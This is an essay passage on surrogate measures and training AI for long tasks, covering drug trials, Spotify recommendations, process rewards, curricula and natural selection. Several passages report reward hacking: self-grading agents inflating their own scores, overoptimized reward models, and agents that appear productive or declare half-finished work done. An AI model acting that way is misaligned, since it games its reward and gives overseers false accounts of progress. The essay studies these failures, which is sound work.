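The investigators didn't know how the drugs killed people. The simplest explanation is that the drugs also did harm that didn't act through the surrogate. But even an action that works only through a helpful sign can improve that sign and still do harm on balance. Statisticians call such reversals the surrogate paradox.

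*Novel Criteria to Exclude the Surrogate Paradox and Their Optimalities* (Yin, Liu and colleagues, 2016) discusses an example with invented probabilities, applied here to 1,000 patients. For 300 of them, the chance of survival is 98% with a regular heartbeat and zero without one. For the other 700, it is 99% with a regular heartbeat and 98% without. A drug affects survival only through the heartbeat. It makes the heartbeat regular in nearly all of the 700 but disrupts it in some of the 300.

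| | 300 patients who need a regular heartbeat | 700 others | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regular heartbeat without the drug | 294 | 14 | 308 |
| Regular heartbeat with the drug | 237 | 693 | 930 |
| Survivors without the drug | 288 | 686 | 974 |
| Survivors with the drug | 232 | 693 | 925 |

The drug triples the number of patients with a regular heartbeat, and a regular heartbeat raises the average patient's chance of survival by 30 percentage points. Yet the drug kills 49 people, because it improves the heartbeat of patients whose survival hardly depends on it and worsens the heartbeat of those whose survival depends on it most. If doctors could tell the two groups apart, they could avoid this mistake by calculating the effect for each. Surrogacy fails when group membership is hidden, because membership influences both heartbeat and survival.

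Yin and colleagues derive a threshold for the surrogate's own effect on the outcome, above which the paradox is impossible if the action works only through the surrogate. In this example the threshold is about 37 percentage points and the actual effect is 30, so their test correctly doesn't rule out the paradox. A positive effect is therefore not enough to rule it out unless the effect is also large.

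*Developing retinal biomarkers of neurological disease* lists three questions that the epidemiologist Tyler VanderWeele proposed for spotting a dangerous surrogate. Could the treatment harm the outcome by another route? Could a third factor explain why the surrogate and the outcome go together? Could the treatment change the surrogate in different people from those whose outcome depends on it? Answering these questions requires knowing how the treatment works. *Meta-Analysis of High-Dimensional Surrogate Markers* (2026) gives formal conditions that rule out the paradox. One is that treated people do better than untreated people with the same surrogate value, but checking this directly requires the late outcomes that the surrogate was supposed to replace.

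### Sixty days of podcast listening

Surrogates work much better when the delay is short and cases are plentiful. Recommendation systems commonly pick whatever a user is most likely to click on. Maystre, Russo and Zhao (2023), in *Optimizing Audio Recommendations for the Long-Term*, describe how the streaming company Spotify changed this for podcasts. They trained a model to predict on how many of the next 60 days a user would return to a show after trying it, and then ranked shows by

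$$\text{score} = P(\text{user tries the show}) \times (1 + \text{expected return days})$$

If 10% of users try a show and then return to it on 2 days, the show scores 0.3. A show that 5% try, and then return to on 11 days, scores 0.6 and ranks higher.

In a randomized test, each user got one recommendation, and the researchers tracked listening for 60 days. Among users for whom the choice of method made a difference, the new ranking raised total listening to the recommended show by 81%, even though fewer people tried the show. The test also checked the surrogacy assumption that people who find a show through a recommendation return to it as often as people who find it through search. The model's predictions relied on this assumption because some of its training data came from people who had used search, and they matched the results almost perfectly.

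This system still had to wait 60 days to learn anything about a new show. In *Impatient Bandits*, Zhang, Baldwin-McDonald and colleagues (2025) removed most of that wait. Their model first learns from older shows how each day's listening relates to the 60-day total. For a new show, it starts with a broad estimate based on those older shows and revises it with each day's listening data. If many people return on days two, three and five, the estimate rises long before day 60.

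Spotify compared the two systems in a two-month randomized test with hundreds of millions of users. The control version learned only from users who had discovered a show at least 60 days earlier and used a default value for newer shows. For recently released shows, the new version led to nearly 30% more first listens per recommendation shown, and over 50% more listening time in the following 60 days. Across all shows, listening time rose by more than 10%, while first listens fell slightly. Spotify has since adopted the method.

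In simulations with Spotify data, an algorithm that rewarded a single early sign, whether the user came back the next day, kept making poor choices however long it ran. The new method did almost as well as a hypothetical algorithm that gets all 60 days of data immediately. But when Zhang and colleagues removed what the method had learned from older shows, it did about as well as waiting the full 60 days, so early data were valuable only in combination with many completed cases.

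Sixty days of listening is itself a surrogate for what Spotify and its users want, and someone can listen for hours out of habit without being glad of it. The experiment shows that early signs can replace a two-month wait. Replacing a ten-year wait this way would require thousands of completed ten-year cases that resemble the new ones.

### Rewarding single steps

Developers of language models use surrogates within an episode, called process rewards. A process reward grades a step, such as one line of a proof, before the final result is known. People can't grade every step of every training episode by hand, so developers usually train a process reward model, a network that predicts the grade. They get the grades for training this model in three main ways.

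The first way is to ask people. In 2022, Jonathan Uesato and colleagues at DeepMind compared step grades with outcome rewards on school mathematics problems. Both led to about the same share of right answers, and outcome rewards took less labelling, but step grades mattered for the quality of the reasoning. Among solutions with the right answer, the best system reduced the share with faulty reasoning to 3.4%, from a previous best of 14.0%.

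In 2023, Hunter Lightman and colleagues at OpenAI collected about 800,000 human grades for individual steps in solutions to difficult, competition-style math problems. They used reward models to pick the best of up to 1,860 solutions to each problem. The reward model trained on step grades picked a correct solution 78.2% of the time, compared with 72.4% for one trained on final answers. This is good evidence that step grades help a reward model recognize correct solutions, but the experiment didn't use the grades to train the model that wrote the solutions.

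A cheaper way to grade steps is to sample continuations, which *Math-Shepherd* (2023) popularized for mathematics. A model finishes the solution several times from a given step, and the step's grade depends on how many attempts reach the right answer. If 6 of 8 do, the step scores 0.75, with a standard error of about 0.15. Grading every step of a 20-step solution this way takes 160 continuations. The method estimates a value function by repeated sampling. It needs a quick check of the final answer, so it can't be used for tasks whose results take a long time to arrive.

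The remaining option is to have a language model do the grading. Like human grading, this doesn't need a final result, so in principle it suits slow tasks. Some safety proposals, such as Google DeepMind's MONA, also rely on approving steps in advance. But the grades can only be as good as the grader's foresight. Few people can reliably tell in the first month whether a business strategy will work, even if they can see that a line of algebra is wrong.

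### Step rewards for agents

Work from 2025 and 2026 has extended process rewards from mathematics to agents that act over many turns. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) mention several approaches in *Co-Evolution of Policy and Internal Reward for Language Agents*. One of them, AgentPRM, uses temporal-difference learning to estimate how promising an agent's position is and how much progress an action makes. Others derive step rewards from final results or from comparisons between whole episodes, without humans grading each step.

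Wang and colleagues have the model grade its own progress. Before each action, it writes a brief judgement of whether it is on track. A positive judgement scores 0.1, a negative one scores -0.1 and a neutral one scores 0. They add the sum of these scores to the final reward and train the model with GRPO.

On the household tasks of ALFWorld, a model with 4 billion parameters succeeded 86.7% of the time when trained with plain GRPO. Its success rate rose to 91.4% when it also wrote the judgements but wasn't rewarded for them, and to 96.9% when it was. Across three models and three benchmarks, rewarding the judgements added between 0.8 and 8.5 percentage points. Often more than half of the total gain came from the model stopping to assess its situation, which helps it as it acts and has little to do with late rewards.

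The judgements also don't help the algorithm credit individual steps, because GRPO still spreads the episode's total reward evenly over all its tokens. But the extra reward can separate promising failures from hopeless ones, which is useful early in training, when every attempt at a task may fail.

An agent that grades its own actions can cheat by grading them too generously. An ALFWorld episode can last 50 steps, so an agent that praises itself at every step could collect 5 points, while completing the task typically earns 1. Wang and colleagues therefore give the self-assigned grades no weight for the first 40 training steps, raise the weight to its full value by training step 50, and reduce it again between training steps 70 and 80, so that only success is rewarded at the end of training.

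There is a mathematical reason for removing the extra reward. In 1999, Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell showed that one can add a reward of the form

$$F = \gamma\,\Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t)$$

without changing which policy is best, for any function $\Phi$ of the situation. Moving forward earns exactly what moving back costs, so an agent gains nothing by going in circles. RUDDER's redistributed rewards cancel in much the same way. Self-praise doesn't have this form, and an agent that keeps earning it has a reason to prolong the episode. Fading it out solves the problem for household tasks, where the real result arrives within minutes. If the real result took ten years, there would be nothing to switch back to.

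### Why hard optimization breaks the relation

A learned surrogate summarizes what happened under past behaviour. Training then changes the behaviour, and the summary can stop being true.

Athey and colleagues give the example of clicks as a surrogate for purchases. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a shop has mostly run informative advertisements. Out of 1,000 people who see one, 20 click and 2 of those buy something, so each click predicts 0.1 purchases. A clickbait advertisement shown to 1,000 people gets 60 clicks, which predicts 6 purchases. Clicks were a good sign of interest while nobody was trying to get them by other means. But people who click on clickbait rarely want the product, so the advertisement leads to only 0.3 purchases on average. A system that maximizes clicks will switch to clickbait, tripling predicted sales while actual sales fall by 85%.

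Adding a second sign, such as time spent on the website, makes this trick less effective. Athey and colleagues recommend such combinations and make the same point about teaching to the test. However, a strong optimizer can look for behaviour that raises both signs without raising sales, and the more options it can try, the more likely it is to find some.

Even without such tricks, selecting for a high score also selects for errors that raise the score. Suppose the score equals true quality plus an independent error that varies just as much, both following a bell curve. The best-scoring of 1,000 candidates will then appear to be about 4.6 standard deviations of true quality above average but will actually be only about 2.3 above. Selection still improves quality here, but it does harm when the highest scores come from unusual cases that the surrogate has never learned to score accurately.

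Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton studied this at OpenAI in 2022, in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. They treated one large reward model as the true judge, trained smaller reward models to imitate it, and then optimized answers against the imitations. When they picked the best of many answers, the true score changed roughly according to

$$R(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d)$$

where $d$ measures how far the selected answers have moved from the model's usual ones, and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are constants that depend on the imitation. The gain is largest at $d = \alpha/2\beta$. At twice that distance, according to the formula, nothing is left of it, although the imitation's score is still rising. Larger imitations and more training data made the true score hold up better. The experiment used a model in place of human judgement, so the exact curve may not carry over to other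 surrogates, but the rise and fall is what one would expect whenever a score is accurate only near familiar behaviour.

Developers can limit the damage by keeping the policy close to behaviour covered by the surrogate's training data, though the policy will then improve less. They can also collect new outcomes and retrain the surrogate. They shouldn't check the trained policy with a similar surrogate. In their survey of long tasks, Chen and colleagues warn that the step signals used to train agents and those used to evaluate them may share the same assumptions about what counts as progress. If so, an agent that has learned to appear productive without making progress would score well on both.

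The feedback delay determines how quickly outcomes can correct the surrogate. At Spotify, some listeners reach the end of their 60 days every day, so a change in how early listening relates to later listening shows up within two months. A model that trains on predicted ten-year profits, at six minutes per update, completes 150 updates in 15 hours. By then it may be choosing strategies unlike any in the historical data, and the first actual results of those strategies will take ten years to arrive.

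## Breaking long tasks into shorter ones for training

Developers can sometimes reward the real outcome, rather than an early sign of it, and arrange the training so that the system doesn't have to master a long task all at once. They can run the task in a simulator, train a fast network on the results of a slow search, begin with shorter versions of the task, or group many small decisions into a few large ones.

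### Fast simulation and self-play

In April 2019, the AI system OpenAI Five beat the world champions at Dota 2, a video game in which two teams of five try to destroy each other's base. A match lasts about 45 minutes. The system acted 7.5 times a second, so a match had about 20,000 steps, compared with about 80 moves in a game of chess. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2019) describes how the system was trained.

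The system learned by self-play, with 80% of its training games against its current version and the rest against older versions. Each game ran at about half the normal speed so that the machines could run more than twice as many games at once. Tens of thousands of processors generated the experience in parallel. In a second training run, each update used about 36 hours of play and took around two seconds, or roughly seven years of experience an hour.

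To measure how far ahead the system looked, Berner and colleagues used

$$H = \frac{T}{1-\gamma}$$

where $T$ is the 0.133 seconds between actions and $\gamma$ is the discount factor. Over the first run, they raised this span from 60 seconds to 840, or 14 minutes, which is still less than a third of a match.

| Span | Discount factor per action | Weight of a reward 45 minutes away |
|---|---|---|
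| 60 seconds | 0.9978 | $3 \times 10^{-20}$ |
| 180 seconds | 0.9993 | 0.0000003 |
| 360 seconds | 0.9996 | 0.0006 |
| 840 seconds | 0.9998 | 0.04 |

At the start of a full-length match, winning therefore counted for at most 4% of its full value, and early in training it counted for practically nothing. The system could still learn good openings because it was also rewarded for events during the match, such as collecting resources, with the other team's rewards subtracted. Members of the project team who knew the game chose these rewards at the start of the project, and Berner and colleagues say the rewards were important for successful training.

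When OpenAI resumed training an agent that had learned with a span of 180 seconds, lengthening the span to 6 to 12 minutes raised its win rate, with diminishing returns. The agent from the second training run never used a span longer than 6 minutes, but it won over 98% of its games against the final version of the first agent. The second run had better settings from the beginning, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the span. It does show that an agent can play a 45-minute game at champion level without looking 45 minutes ahead, presumably because a team's resources and surviving buildings after six minutes already reflect most of what its earlier actions achieved.

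Running games in parallel produces more data but doesn't shorten a match, which could take two hours at half speed. Waiting for each match to finish before updating would have allowed about 2,200 updates in the 180 days of training, whereas OpenAI Five made about 7 million. Early in the project, OpenAI collected complete matches, but the network had gone through thousands of updates by the time the data arrived, and adjustments based on the old data were often useless or harmful. In the final system, the machines sent data after every 34 seconds of play, and the value function, having learned from a huge number of finished matches, could estimate how the rest of the match would go.

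Berner and colleagues expected their methods to work for any continuous zero-sum contest between two teams that developers can simulate in hundreds of thousands of copies. No such simulator exists for a company or a society. The simulator for Dota 2 is the game itself, and its code defines what follows from every action. Nobody has written down the rules by which customers, competitors and regulators respond to a company. When the game's publisher changed the rules, OpenAI could load the new version and continue training, whereas developers simulating a market would have to work out for themselves how it had changed.

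Self-play can't supply realistic customers for an AI that runs a company either. A copy of the system is a good opponent in Dota 2 because the rules decide who wins, but a company's customers aren't copies of the AI. If developers used language models to play the customers, the AI would learn what persuades language models, which may not persuade people.

In *Scaling to Long Horizons* (AI Engineer, 2026), a talk by Ross and Chengxi Taylor of General Reasoning, Chengxi Taylor argues that current simulations capture too little of how actors with different beliefs and goals affect each other. Her company's benchmark KellyBench avoids this problem by replaying history. AI agents start with £100,000 and bet on a season of Premier League football in a simulation of past betting markets. In the results she presented, all the leading models lost money on average.

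A replay works for football betting because a small bettor barely affects the matches or the odds. It would work much less well for a company that cuts its prices, because the record doesn't show how competitors would have responded. Climate policy has the same problem.

### Letting a slow search teach a fast network

A game program can find better moves by search, which means trying out many continuations before it chooses. Expert iteration trains a network to produce the results of the search directly. Thomas Anthony, Zheng Tian and David Barber introduced the method in 2017 for the board game Hex. DeepMind developed much the same idea independently for AlphaGo Zero, and then for AlphaZero, which learned chess, Go and the Japanese game shogi without any human games. AlphaZero's training repeats a loop:

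1. For the current position, the network outputs a probability for each legal move and an estimate of who will win.
2. A search explores the more promising continuations, using the network's estimates to judge the positions they lead to. AlphaZero ran 800 such simulations per move during training.
3. The program picks a move, favouring those the search visited most often, and plays on in this way until the game ends.
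4. Training shifts the network's move probabilities towards the search's visit shares, and its estimate of the winner towards the actual result.
5. The improved network guides the next round of searches.

Leaving out a term that keeps the parameters small, the penalty for each position is

$$(z - v)^2 - \sum_a \pi(a)\,\ln p(a)$$

where $z$ is the result of the game, $v$ is the network's estimate of it, $\pi(a)$ is the share of visits that went to move $a$, and $p(a)$ is the network's probability for that move.

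Suppose the network gives a sacrifice a probability of 5%, but the search finds that it wins material six moves later and uses 600 of its 800 visits on it. The network then trains towards a target probability of 75%. This target applies to a single decision and is available before the game ends. An 80-move game provides 80 such targets, along with one final result.

Each round builds on the previous one. If a search looks ten moves ahead and the network learns to recognize what the search found, the next search can look ten moves ahead and judge the positions there with estimates that already reflect another ten moves. In this idealized picture, eight rounds cover an 80-move game even though no search looks more than ten moves ahead. The process resembles temporal-difference learning, except that information moves back ten moves at a time instead of one.

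A language model can search by attempting the same problem many times. A model that solves a problem 10% of the time has an 88% chance of solving it at least once in 20 attempts. Training the model on its correct solutions then makes it more likely to succeed on the first attempt. This requires a quick way to check answers, which is often available in mathematics and programming.

Search also requires knowing what each move would lead to without making it. In chess, the rules determine this exactly. A business strategist can imagine how a competitor would respond to a lower price, but a search based on these predictions is only as good as the predictions. Search also makes errors in the estimates worse, because it selects the positions with the highest estimated values, including those that are overrated. The final result of a chess game exposes an overrated position the same day, while the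 same correction for a ten-year business strategy would take ten years.

### Starting near the goal

A curriculum orders training tasks from easy to hard. One way to make a long task easier is to start the learner close to the goal and gradually move the starting point back. A policy that gets each step right 90% of the time completes a 100-step task about once in 38,000 attempts, but it succeeds 35% of the time when it starts 10 steps from the goal.

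Suppose practice makes those last ten steps 99% reliable, and the start then moves back by another ten. The success rate from the new start is $0.9^{10} \times 0.99^{10}$, or about 32%. If this continues, the final stage, from the original start, begins with a success rate of

$$0.9^{10} \times 0.99^{90} \approx 0.14$$

Getting one success at each of the ten stages takes about 47 attempts in total. Training requires far more than one success per stage, but even a thousand per stage would take at most about 47,000 attempts. In the same number of attempts, a learner that always started from the beginning with the untrained policy would succeed about once on average.

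*Depth Before Breadth* (Du, Liu et al., 2026) applies the idea to language-model agents. The method needs a record of one successful attempt at each training task. It restores the environment to a point near the end of that record and trains the model to finish from there. Once the model does so reliably, the method moves the starting point back a few steps, and it repeats this until the model starts from the beginning of the task.

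As the start moves back, the final reward has to cover more and more actions. Du and colleagues therefore split each attempt into an opening and a finish. The model generates eight short openings from the current start, then makes two attempts to finish from each distinct situation the openings reach. Suppose four openings reach situation A, where both finishes succeed, and the other four reach situation B, where one of the two succeeds. The average completion rate over the openings is 75%, so the actions that led to A get an advantage of +0.25 and those that led to B get −0.25. The successful finish from B gets +1 and the failed one −1. The two finishes from A both get 0, since they ended equally well. An opening earns credit for reaching a situation the model can already finish from, which may be only a few steps away even when the goal is distant.

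Practising along a fixed record makes the model repetitive. Late in this phase on WebShop, the simulated shopping task, all eight openings led to the same situation in 46% of groups. In a second phase, the model therefore starts from the real beginning, plays its own opening, and practises finishing from wherever that leads. These openings gradually get longer.

The 1.5-billion-parameter model solved 90.1% of ALFWorld's household tasks and 80.2% of WebShop's tasks, and the 7-billion-parameter model solved 96.1% and 82.6%. These scores are 16 to 24 points above the GRPO baselines that HCAPO and GACA also used. They beat GiGPO, a method that compares actions taken in the same situation, by 3 to 5 points on ALFWorld and 10 to 15 on WebShop. Each part of the method seems to help. On WebShop, the smaller model reached 68.8% with the backward phase alone, 74.7% with the forward phase added, and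 80.2% with the split credit in both phases.

But Zhu and colleagues' GraphHCA, which starts every episode at the beginning and needs no records of successful attempts, did about as well on WebShop in their own tests and about 1 to 6 points better on ALFWorld. These tasks may be too easy to show what a curriculum can do. Even before training, the smaller model completed 4.1% of the ALFWorld tasks, which is far more than 1 in 38,000. A better test would be a task that the untrained model almost never completes.

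The method also requires restoring the environment to an intermediate point, as Du and colleagues acknowledge. That is easy in a simulated kitchen. There are plenty of records of successful companies, but nobody can return a company to its state a year before it succeeded and let an AI try several times to reach the same success.

### Chaining short problems

Developers can also build long tasks out of short ones. Motwani and colleagues, in *h1* (2025), joined school mathematics problems into chains in which later problems depend on earlier answers. If the answer to the first problem is 12, for example, the second might be to find the price of 12 boxes. The model gets a reward only for the final result, and the chains get longer during training.

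Training on chains of sixth-grade problems raised accuracy on harder benchmarks, including the AIME competition, by a factor of up to 2.06. We can't tell from this factor how accurate the model became, since a rise from 5% to 10% would also double accuracy. But because the individual problems were easy, the improvement suggests that the model learned something about keeping a long calculation in order. It also improved on other reasoning tasks and on tests with long inputs.

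*h1* shows theoretically that such a curriculum needs exponentially fewer samples than training on full-length chains from the start. If a model solves each problem half the time, it completes a chain of ten about once in 1,024 attempts. If it has already practised chains of nine until it solves each problem 95% of the time, it completes a chain of ten about 32% of the time, even if it solves the new problem only half the time. The model can then learn about as much from a final reward as it would from grades for every step.

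Joining short tasks into longer ones suits tasks that a computer can both assemble and grade. A program can produce millions of chains of math problems and calculate their answers in advance. It can't produce a realistic ten-year business plan by joining 500 weekly tasks, because it can't calculate how the result of one week would change the next.

### Making fewer, larger decisions

More data can't always make up for the length of a task. *Horizon Reduction Makes RL Scalable* (Park, Frans and colleagues, 2025) tested this with simulated robots that had to move eight cubes, solve button puzzles or walk through a giant maze. The algorithms learned from fixed collections of recorded behaviour, of one million to one billion steps. In the recordings, robots moved cubes, pressed buttons or walked around at random, without regard to the later test goals.

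The table gives success rates on a puzzle with 20 buttons, where pressing one button also switches its neighbours. The standard method updates its value estimates one step at a time. The second method is identical except that it updates them 25 steps at a time. SHARSA, which Park and colleagues developed, also chooses intermediate goals.

| Recorded steps | Standard method | 25-step updates | SHARSA |
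|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 17% | 0% | 0% |
| 10 million | 19% | 40% | 95% |
| 100 million | 19% | 71% | 96% |
| 1 billion | 16% | 71% | 96% |

Training the standard method on a thousand times more data did not improve its results. It usually achieved one of the five test goals and never achieved the other four. Using networks up to 35 times larger improved some results but didn't solve the tasks. Changing the learning rate, the batch size or the length of training didn't solve them either. On versions of the tasks with fewer objects, the same methods generally improved with more data.

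Park and colleagues attribute the failure partly to errors that accumulate in the value function. Temporal-difference learning moves each estimate towards the next one, so it also copies the next estimate's error. With updates of $n$ steps, the target is

$$r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \dots + \gamma^{n-1} r_{t+n-1} + \gamma^n Q(s_{t+n}, a_{t+n})$$

where $Q(s,a)$ is the estimated return after taking action $a$ in situation $s$. The first $n$ rewards come straight from the record, and only the last term is an estimate. Suppose each copy adds an error of 0.1, always in the same direction. Over 4,096 steps, one-step updates accumulate an error of about 410, while 64-step updates need only 64 copies and accumulate 6.4.

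An experiment with a combination lock supports this explanation. The learner had to choose correctly between two actions in each of up to 4,096 situations, and a mistake sent it back to the start. One-step updates led to much larger errors in the value function than 64-step updates, and the errors grew with distance from the goal. A simple table of values could have solved the task exactly, because there were few situations and the data covered all of them. The task's length was therefore an obstacle for the neural-network algorithm, consistent with theorems showing that length alone needn't make learning hard.

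Long tasks also complicate the policy, because the best next movement may depend on a goal hundreds of steps away. SHARSA divides this problem between two networks. One proposes 32 situations that the robot might reach 25 steps later, and a value function picks the best. The other has learned from the recordings which movements lead from one situation to another 25 steps later. A task of 500 steps becomes about 20 choices of intermediate goal, each followed by a short series of movements.

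On the task with eight cubes, the standard method and the one with longer updates both scored zero regardless of the amount of data. SHARSA reached 36% with 100 million steps but only 21% with a billion. No method mastered all four tasks. The approach also assumes that the recordings show competent behaviour over short stretches, even if nobody in them was pursuing the final goal. Records of office work might well meet this condition, but the value function would still have to predict which intermediate goals lead to a good result.

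### When good pieces make a good whole

All of these techniques require that the pieces can be graded and that doing each piece well means doing the whole task well. The design of the chained mathematics problems almost guarantees the second condition, because correct links produce a correct final answer. That condition can fail in ordinary agent work. Chen and colleagues describe agents that lose track of an earlier decision, declare a half-finished job done or drift from their goal, and they note that tests of single steps reveal none of these failures.

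The second condition can also fail when every piece gets a good grade. Suppose a factory manager skips maintenance and saves 1 million euros a quarter for five years, until a breakdown costs 50 million. Each of the 20 quarters looks better than it would have with proper maintenance, yet the factory ends up 30 million worse off. To prevent this, the grade for each quarter would have to include the condition in which the manager leaves the factory:

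$$\text{grade} = \text{profit} + V(\text{end of quarter}) - V(\text{start of quarter})$$

If $V$ falls by an extra 2.5 million for every quarter without maintenance, skipping maintenance lowers each grade by 1.5 million, and the reductions over 20 grades add up to the true loss of 30 million.

The difficulty is finding $V$. OpenAI Five learned it from finished matches, and Du and colleagues estimated it by having the model finish the task twice from the same situation. A factory owner could learn it from the records of similar machines that have broken down. For a new kind of machine, nobody would know how much a skipped inspection lowers $V$ until the first ones started to fail.

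## How natural selection grades long-run effects

The 2022 claim that AI may plan worse than people rests on the assumption that natural selection acted on effects that took decades to appear. Selection did act on such effects, though usually more weakly than on quick ones. It also gave people rewards and an ability to learn, both of which work much faster than selection.

### The Price equation

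The evolutionary biologist Steven Frank treats natural selection as a learning algorithm. In *Generalization as the great leap in evolvability* (2026), he compares the environments of past generations to training data and new environments to test data.

A short equation, which George Price published in 1970, gives the change in a trait's average from one generation to the next. Let $\theta_i$ be the trait value of type $i$, $q_i$ its share of the population, and $w_i$ its number of offspring divided by the population's average. Let $\Delta\theta_i$ be the difference between its offspring's trait and its own. Frank (2025), in *The Price equation reveals a universal force-metric-bias law of algorithmic learning*, derives the equation by writing out the new average and subtracting the old one:

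$$\Delta\bar\theta = \sum_i q_i w_i(\theta_i + \Delta\theta_i) - \sum_i q_i\theta_i = \mathrm{Cov}(w,\theta) + \mathrm{E}(w\,\Delta\theta)$$

The covariance is positive if individuals with more of the trait leave more offspring. The second term covers differences between parents and offspring, such as those caused by mutation. *The Mathematics of Evolution* (2022) calls the two terms "natural selection" and "environmental change".

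Suppose that 20% of a population inherit a tendency to store food, and that each child takes after one parent. Storing food takes time, so these people have 0.1 fewer children on average in their twenties. But more of them survive a famine in their thirties, which gives them 0.2 more children later. They average 2.1 children in total, compared with 2.0 for everyone else. The covariance is then about 0.008, so the share of food-storers rises from 20% to 20.8% in one generation. If 1% of their children fail to inherit the tendency, the second term lowers the share by about 0.2 points.

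The equation uses only the lifetime total, so it doesn't matter whether the famine comes two years after the food is stored or fifteen, or whether the benefit depends on one cause or a chain of fifty. Nobody has to work out that the stored food made the difference. A reinforcement learning algorithm has to divide a return among thousands of actions. But a gene stays the same throughout a life, so selection can act on its total effect without dividing the credit among the actions it influenced.

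Frank stresses that the equation describes change and assumes nothing about its causes. A useless gene can spread because it is next to a useful one on a chromosome, much as GRPO rewards a pointless detour in a successful episode. Sexual reproduction reshuffles genes and gradually separates such pairs.

The covariance also leaves out any benefit that everyone shares. If some people's restraint preserves a forest for a whole valley, people who don't restrain themselves gain just as much, so their relative number of offspring doesn't fall. If restraint leaves the people who practise it with fewer offspring, it becomes rarer. The benefits of good climate policy are mostly shared like this, so there is little reason to think that selection ever directly favoured a talent for it.

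Delay itself matters a little when a population is growing, because children born earlier have their own children earlier. With growth of 1% a year, a child born when its mother is 40 adds about 82% as much to the mother's share of the future population as one born when she is 20. This works like a discount factor, but human populations grew extremely slowly for most of prehistory, so the discount must usually have been close to zero.

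### One noisy score per life

The lifetime total is a very noisy score. In a stable population, people have two surviving children on average, and if luck alone decides the number, its variance is about 2. A gene with a 1% advantage adds 0.02 children. With $n$ carriers and $n$ others, the difference between the two averages has a standard error of

$$\sqrt{\frac{2}{n}+\frac{2}{n}} = \frac{2}{\sqrt n}$$

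The advantage equals two standard errors when each group contains 40,000 lives. The same lives can provide evidence about many genes at once, just as a learner can use the same episodes to judge many decisions.

The physicist David MacKay estimated in a 2003 textbook how much information a population's genes can gain through natural selection. In his simplified model, a population that reproduces without sex gains roughly one bit per generation. With sex, the limit grows with the square root of the genome's size, because sex combines good genes from different individuals. A genome with 100 million relevant positions could gain up to about 10,000 bits per generation. This is far more information than one pass/fail grade provides, but gaining it requires the lifetimes of a whole population.

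### Late effects and relatives

An effect can change someone's number of offspring only if it comes before they finish reproducing. Suppose a woman who survives long enough has a child every three years from age 18 to 42, for a total of nine. A mutation that kills her at 17 prevents all nine births. One that kills her at 29 prevents the last five, and one that kills her at 43 prevents none. A mutation that kills later also affects fewer people, because some carriers will already have died of something else.

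*Horizons in the evolution of aging* describes how the strength of selection on survival often declines with age, starting when reproduction begins, although selection on fertility can rise or fall before then. Genes that do harm only late in life can therefore accumulate. A gene that raises fertility at 20 and causes heart disease at 65 can even spread because of its early effect. The 2022 claim that selection acted just as strongly on effects decades away is too strong. It can be roughly true for effects on children born in a person's thirties, but it is false for most effects on the person's own old age.

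Later effects can still count through relatives. According to a rule that William Hamilton published in 1964, selection favours helping a relative if

$$rb > c$$

where $c$ is the number of offspring the helper gives up, $b$ is the number the relative gains, and $r$ is how closely they are related. For a mother and daughter, $r = 1/2$. A woman who forgoes one more child of her own must therefore enable her daughter to raise more than two extra children. After menopause, when she has no children left to forgo, the requirement is much weaker. The same logic applies after death, for example if she leaves behind a well or a habit of storing food that helps her descendants. But $r$ halves with each generation, and strangers may share the benefit.

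The best-known evidence comes from grandmothers. Kristen Hawkes and colleagues studied the Hadza, hunter-gatherers in Tanzania, and found that when a mother was nursing a newborn, her older children's weight depended on how much food their grandmother gathered. In 2004, Mirkka Lahdenperä and colleagues reported that women in Finnish and Canadian records from the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries had about two extra grandchildren for every ten years they lived beyond 50. Two grandchildren carry, on average, as many of a woman's genes as one child.

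Healthy or prosperous families may have both longer-lived grandmothers and more surviving children, so the records probably overstate the effect of grandmothers' help. Kim Hill and Magdalena Hurtado calculated from data on the Ache of Paraguay that this help was too small to explain why women stop having children in midlife. Kachel, Premo and Hublin (2011) found in a simulation that it didn't explain long human lives either, but Kim, Coxworth and Hawkes (2012) found in another that it could have lengthened lives to human levels in under 60,000 years. The critics mostly dispute how much grandmothers' help explains. There is much better evidence that it can keep grandchildren alive, so selection probably did act on some effects that appeared after a woman's last birth.

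### How chance swamps small advantages

Even a useful gene usually disappears. It starts as a single copy, and its first carrier may die young or pass on the other copy of the gene. The population geneticist Motoo Kimura worked out the chance that a new mutation eventually spreads to everyone:

$$P = \frac{1-e^{-2s}}{1-e^{-4Ns}}$$

Here $s$ is the advantage of carrying one copy, and $N$ is the effective population size, which is the size of an idealized population in which chance would have as much influence as in the real one. Geneticists commonly estimate that the long-run $N$ for humans is about 10,000.

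In a population of 10,000, chance dominates when a mutation's advantage is below roughly $1/2N$, or 0.00005. An advantage of 0.001 is twenty times larger and amounts to one extra child per 500 people. But a new mutation with that advantage spreads to everyone only about 0.2% of the time, compared with 0.005% for a neutral mutation.

Successful mutations also take a long time to spread. For an advantage of $s = 0.001$, the standard approximation $(2/s)\ln(2N)$ gives about 20,000 generations, while *Homo sapiens* has existed for only about 10,000 generations. An advantage of 0.01 cuts the time to about 2,000 generations. Selection can act faster on a trait when many genes already contribute to its variation, and people inherited much of their mental equipment from ancestors who had far longer to evolve. Still, our species has had little time to acquire new abilities through single mutations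 with small benefits.

A mutation that helps only during rare events usually has a small average advantage. Suppose a drought kills 10% of a population once every twenty generations, and a mutation that improves planning prevents a tenth of those deaths among its carriers. The average advantage is only $0.1 \times 0.1 / 20 = 0.0005$ per generation, so the mutation would disappear 99.9% of the time. If it also helped carriers find food every week, the weekly benefit would probably matter much more to its spread.

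### Conditions that never occurred

Natural selection can spread a gene only because of what the gene's carriers have already achieved, so it couldn't have prepared people specifically for pension funds or nuclear reactors. Frank's 2026 article explains why people might cope with them anyway. A nervous system could evolve to recognize the exact outline of a rattlesnake or to recognize snakes in general. The general ability also works on snake species that the animal's ancestors never met.

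Frank bases his argument on machine learning, where networks with far more parameters than they need to fit their data often do better on new cases than smaller networks. He predicts that organisms with more complex gene regulation also generalize better, so animals should generalize better than yeast, and yeast better than bacteria. He offers no new data, and genes differ from neural networks in many ways. But he cites a 2008 study by Parter and colleagues in which circuits that had evolved in varying environments could also handle new ones. If planning generalizes in the same way, selection on plans for next week or next winter could have produced some ability to plan for decades.

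### Rewards that arrive early

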